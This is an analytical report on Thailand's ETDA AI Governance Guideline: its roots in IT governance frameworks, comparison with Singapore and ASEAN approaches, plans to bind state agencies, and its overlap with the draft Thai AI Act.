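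The cycle may have come through the AI Ethics Guideline. Kiattisin and colleagues call their component for regulators "Evaluate, Regulate and Monitor", and its processes include "Risk Optimization", "Resource Optimization" and "Stakeholder Engagement". These names closely follow COBIT, an IT governance framework from the professional association ISACA, although COBIT isn't in their reference list. COBIT's governance domain is called "Evaluate, Direct and Monitor" and in turn follows ISO/IEC 38500. The cycle therefore very probably belongs to this tradition of IT governance, but there is no evidence that the AIGC took it directly from an ISO standard.

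ETDA changed the order used in ISO/IEC 38500, which starts with evaluation, so that a bank's board would judge whether automated lending was a good idea before directing anyone to build it. ETDA puts evaluation last, as a review of results, and handles the earlier judgement in its strategy steps. Because the cycle repeats, the order matters mainly the first time, before the bank has spent any money.

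### What is Thai about it

The guideline's most distinctive feature is that strategy is one of its three parts. None of the four areas in Singapore's framework is devoted to strategy, and ASEAN's guide discusses commercial objectives in its section on human involvement. Singapore's framework also gives human involvement its own section, whereas ETDA's guideline treats it as one of several tools for managing risk. These choices suit a government that wanted more organisations to adopt AI and an agency that wrote for the executives who would pay for it.

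The six ethics principles are also a Thai selection, even if most of their content is international. ASEAN's guide has seven principles, none of which concerns competitiveness. The AIGC's mission was to fit a framework to Thai conditions, but the slides contain little specific to Thailand beyond these principles and the national AI strategy. All the examples of AI use would make sense in any country, and none of the six use cases in ASEAN's guide is Thai.

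At least one of ETDA's own advisers still uses Singapore's four areas instead of ETDA's three-part design. In *ธรรมาภิบาลการใช้ปัญญาประดิษฐ์ในภาคธุรกิจ*, an article on AI governance in business that ETDA hosts, AIGC expert fellow Pinnaree Tea-makorn organises the subject under those four headings and cites the ASEAN Guide. The AIGC issued its generative AI guideline in October 2024, three months before ASEAN (2025) published a supplement on the same subject.

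The guideline draws heavily on international models, which is convenient for a Thai bank with branches elsewhere in the region. The bank's council, training and three levels of human involvement would be familiar in Singapore. To follow Singapore's framework there, the bank would mainly have to add bias testing, explanations in proportion to risk, and a way for borrowers to have a decision reviewed.

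## From voluntary advice towards binding rules

ETDA wants to make the guideline compulsory for state bodies. It is also preparing a law that would place separate duties on private organisations.

### The guideline among Thailand's other soft law

ETDA's AI governance scheme has four tiers, and the guideline belongs to the third, which consists of practical tools that organisations use internally. The two tiers above it are international cooperation, including UNESCO's ethical principles, and sector regulators, who oversee AI policy in their own fields. ETDA told the Bangkok Post in June 2025 that it planned to release up to 50 guidelines, tools or checklists.

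The Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations of October 2024 is the main addition so far. It extends the 2023 guideline to systems that produce text, images and other content. The 2024 guideline states that an organisation that doesn't follow it breaks no law.

Sector regulators have also written their own guidance, including the Bank of Thailand's AI risk guidelines and the capital market handbook that SEC Thailand revised in August 2026. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services* (2026), the telecom regulator published non-binding guidelines for its licensees on 2 July 2026, covering governance structures, the AI lifecycle and consumer protection. The bank in the loan example would probably give more weight to the central bank's guidelines than to ETDA's, because the central bank supervises it.

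### Soft law or legislation

ETDA argues for starting with soft law because early legislation could over-regulate a technology that is still changing. The generative AI guideline gives this argument some support, since ETDA issued it about 14 months after the 2023 guideline without going to parliament. Mistakes in voluntary advice are also easy to correct. For example, ETDA can rewrite its four factors for choosing a level of human involvement if they work poorly.

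UNESCO's 2025 assessment of Thailand's readiness for AI supports the case for law. It found that implementation was fragmented, that people had no means of redress specific to AI, and that organisations had no duty to tell people when they used AI. Someone refused a loan, for example, may never learn that a model scored the application. An applicant who does find out has to complain under a law written for another purpose, such as data protection. Another bank might handle an identical application quite differently.

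Better advice can't close the second and third gaps. ETDA could add a right of review to its guideline, but the banks that treat applicants worst would be the least likely to adopt it. A common guideline could, however, reduce fragmentation without a law, while 50 separate tools might make it worse.

In practice ETDA has pursued both courses. Around the end of 2024 Sak was still warning against too much regulation. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports that by mid-2025 Sak was stressing that Thailand needed an AI law to manage the technology's effects. These positions are compatible if the law covers only riskier uses, but the change of emphasis suggests that ETDA no longer thought guidelines were enough.

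### Evidence of uptake

Most of the available figures count the people ETDA has reached. Its train-the-trainer programme started with 40 trainers and aims to reach 3,000 executives by 2027, according to GovInsider. ETDA has also trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics, using a simplified version of its advice on generative AI. Its AI Governance Week in 2026 drew more than 1,000 people in person and more than 24,000 online, according to a press release carried in RYT9's *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026).

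None of this shows that any organisation has changed its practices. Better evidence would be a count of how many organisations have set up an AI governance council, assessed a system before launch, or dropped a use of AI because of the risks. No such count is known. The 2023 pilot at Mahidol University could have provided at least a case study, but no results from it are known.

Surveys come a little closer to showing the guideline's effect. ETDA's 2024 readiness survey includes governance as one of its five areas, but an organisation could score well on governance by following the securities regulator's handbook or an ISO standard. *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026) describes a newer Thailand AI Readiness Index, launched on 2 July 2026, which is intended to cover 5,000 organisations in its first year. The index should give a broader picture of preparedness, though it won't necessarily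 show whether the guideline contributed to it.

Posttoday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations worldwide are adopting AI, but only 8% of those have comprehensive governance. If Thailand is at all similar, most organisations that use AI there have yet to do what ETDA recommends, though this is a guess from international data.

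### The plan to bind state agencies

According to earlier statements, state agencies would have to comply with the guideline from 2025, but it was still voluntary when that year ended. In June 2026 ETDA's executive director, Chaichana, again said that it would become mandatory for all state agencies using AI once approved.

The approval that followed was narrower than some reports suggest. According to Thairath Online's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026), a lower committee, the Digital Economy and Society Promotion and Development Committee, met with the digital minister as chair. It agreed only to send the guideline to the National Digital Economy and Society Committee for endorsement and then to the Cabinet for approval. The article's own headline, however, credits the national committee with the approval. Tanaset, a policy specialist at a Thai government research and innovation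 office, also writes that the national committee approved the guideline, and dates the decision to 29 June.

Thairath Online's fuller account is more convincing, because the national board took up the guideline itself two months later. The date of the June meeting is less certain. Thairath Online's article, published on the evening of 30 June, refers to "today's meeting", which would put the meeting a day later than Tanaset does.

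The document was almost certainly the 2023 guideline. Thairath Online calls it the AI Governance Guideline for Executives and lists the same three parts. *’บอร์ดดีอี‘ รื้อแผนดิจิทัลประเทศ* (2026), Bangkokbiznews' article on the later board meeting, uses the same Thai title as Thailand's OECD entry, except that it abbreviates "artificial intelligence" to "AI". ETDA may have edited the text since 2023, but no revised edition is known.

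The national board met on 24 August 2026 under Ekniti Nitithanprapas, a deputy prime minister and the finance minister. According to Bangkokbiznews, the board wanted government departments, public organisations and state enterprises under the digital ministry, including the Thai Meteorological Department and Thailand Post, to try the guideline before other agencies. The aim is to find problems, limitations and effects in actual work, then improve the guideline and extend it more widely. The plan includes model agencies and a systematic evaluation. The board also wanted the guideline to keep up with the technology, suit agencies with different missions and cover education.

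MLex's English summary of the official statement, *Thailand digital agency weighs AI governance sandbox, 5G-Advanced upgrade* (2026), is more tentative. It reports that Thailand was considering a sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out rules. Posttoday still listed the sandbox among ETDA's plans on 18 November.

A trial makes sense because the guideline leaves so much to judgement. Two agencies with the same chatbot might choose different levels of human involvement, and ETDA would want to know that before making the guideline compulsory. A trial could also provide evidence of changed practice, which is lacking so far. But bodies under the digital ministry probably understand AI better than most, so a provincial land office could still struggle to apply a guideline that works for them.

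No Cabinet decision on the guideline is known as of early December 2026. If the Cabinet approves it, the effect may depend on the wording. Chaichana spoke of a mandatory framework, whereas according to Thairath Online, Cabinet approval is meant to let public agencies know about the guideline and implement it. Neither account mentions a penalty for agencies that don't implement it. In either case, a private bank could still ignore the guideline, though a state-owned bank might not be able to.

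### Four years of drafts

Thailand needs legislation to bind private organisations, and has been drafting it since 2022. It began with a draft royal decree on businesses that use AI, followed in 2023 by a draft act to promote AI innovation. Both divided AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and general uses, according to the Bangkok Post. The government decided to combine the two drafts.

ETDA then consulted the public on principles for the combined law, from 10 May to 9 June 2025 according to Global Law Experts' *AI*. Tortermvasana (2025) reported in *Comments sought for principles of AI draft* that the principles focused on high-risk uses and were meant to balance public rights with innovation. According to The Thaiger, ETDA intended to take the draft to the Cabinet by the end of July that year. It missed that target by months, and in June 2026 the committee that considered the guideline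 was still sending the draft AI Act back to ETDA for refinement.

ETDA released the bill for comment in July 2026, but law firms disagree about the day. Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), gives 2 July, the date of the article itself, and expected a hearing of about 30 days. Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Baker McKenzie, and Rajah & Tann's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) both give 9 July. Digital Policy Alert and Tanaset also say the consultation opened on 9 July, with a closing date of 14 August. The most likely explanation is that a text was available on 2 July and the formal consultation began a week later.

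Tanaset, writing just after the consultation closed, listed Cabinet review among the next steps. In mid-November, Posttoday still described the bill as a draft that ETDA was pushing forward. After Cabinet review, it would have to pass parliament. Its contents could change at any of these stages, and organisations have no duty to follow it yet.

### Where the bill and the guideline meet

The guideline and the bill partly overlap, but many of the bill's duties apply only to high-risk AI. The comparison below draws on Tilleke & Gibbins for the bill and ETDA's slides for the guideline.

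| Subject | Guideline | Draft AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The organisation chooses one of three levels, including one where nobody can intervene | Providers of high-risk AI must allow meaningful human control; deployers must assign capable people to oversee it |
| Risk management | The organisation keeps risk within its own risk appetite | Deployers of high-risk AI must run a risk management system, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks |
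| Telling users | The organisation tells users about its AI, its limits and how to disable it | Certain AI-generated content must carry marks or disclosures |
| Complaints | The organisation opens a feedback channel | The regulator may issue guidelines on complaint handling; online platforms must provide reporting channels |
| Self-regulation | The whole guideline depends on it | Following recognised best practice may help a firm qualify for investment promotion |

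The bill distinguishes between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them, but the guideline does not. Under the bill, a bank that bought its loan model would be a deployer, and one that built its own might be both.

The bank's model may not count as high-risk. A royal decree would name the high-risk systems from among those that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Lending isn't on that list, although another decree could require certain systems to have a licence or registration before use. A hospital's diagnostic system is a much more obvious candidate. Human-out-of-the-loop would hardly be compatible with meaningful human control, so the bill would effectively leave the hospital with two of the three options ETDA offers.

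The bill would also restrict an organisation's freedom to set its own risk appetite. A hospital could still decide how many false alarms it would tolerate from its diagnostic system, but it would have to notify the authorities if the system began missing tumours in a way nobody had foreseen. The regulator could issue risk guidelines in 13 areas, including bias prevention, cybersecurity and human oversight. These might eventually replace much of ETDA's advice for high-risk systems, or repeat it with more authority.

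The bill's rules on telling people about AI are narrower than the guideline's. Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video would have to embed machine-readable marks. Anyone who puts AI-generated content on certain subjects, such as elections, investments or the properties of food and drugs, into public systems would have to disclose its origin. Santirongyuth and colleagues include chatbots among the systems with transparency obligations. A loan model produces no such content, and Tilleke & Gibbins list no general duty to tell people that AI helped to decide their case. Based on the Tilleke & Gibbins summary, the bill would leave much of UNESCO's third gap open.

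The regulator may cover complaint handling in its risk guidelines, but the firm's summary doesn't mention an individual right to have a person reconsider an AI decision. Someone refused a loan might find it easier to sue the bank than to get an officer to review the file.

The guideline could still be useful under the new law. The bill provides for self-regulation and best practices, and companies that follow them may have an advantage when the government selects companies for investment promotion. ETDA would have good reason to build on its existing guidelines. The firm's summary doesn't indicate whether the 2023 guideline would qualify.

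### What the bill would add

The guideline doesn't list forbidden uses, but the bill would ban AI that manipulates people with subliminal techniques and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee could add other uses that pose serious risks. The second ban might apply to the bank even if its model isn't high-risk. If the model refused people because of their religion, the data would plainly be irrelevant to repayment. An applicant's district is a harder case, because it may predict repayment and also be a proxy for income or ethnicity.

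Violations would carry administrative fines of 1 million to 5 million baht (roughly $30,000 to $150,000), which could hurt a start-up but might have little effect on a large bank.

Strict liability could cost a bank much more. People who cause damage with AI would be jointly liable for it even if they hadn't acted deliberately or carelessly. The only defences would be force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. Following ETDA's guideline by setting up a council, training staff and assessing risks might help a bank prevent more harm, but it wouldn't be a defence against liability for any harm that still occurred.

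Strict liability could increase the bank's losses when its model wrongly refuses 160 creditworthy applicants each month. If each applicant pays another lender 5,000 baht more in interest, they lose 800,000 baht in total. The bank might have to pay that sum on top of the 480,000 baht it gives up in earnings. However, a court would first have to accept that a refused loan counts as damage, and banks don't generally owe anyone a loan.

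The authorities could also stop a service, though sources differ on how easily. Tanaset says ETDA could suspend or block a system. In Tilleke & Gibbins' more detailed account, the regulator could order an organisation to fix inadequate safeguards, but would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. If the provider still failed to comply, the regulator could ask the court to make internet providers block the system in Thailand. Requiring a court order would protect companies from a hasty shutdown, but a harmful system might keep running in the meantime.

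State agencies would also face requirements that the 2023 guideline does not include. Tanaset lists ethical impact assessments and a public registry of government AI systems. The registry would let citizens find out that an agency uses AI even if the agency does not announce it.

Tilleke & Gibbins expect the duties to start in stages. The core measures on launching AI products would apply as soon as the government publishes the law, and those on risk control, supervision and serious incidents would follow 180 days later. The hospital would have about six months to get its diagnostic system ready. Its work on the voluntary guideline would give it a start on oversight and risk assessment, but not necessarily on keeping logs or reporting to a regulator.
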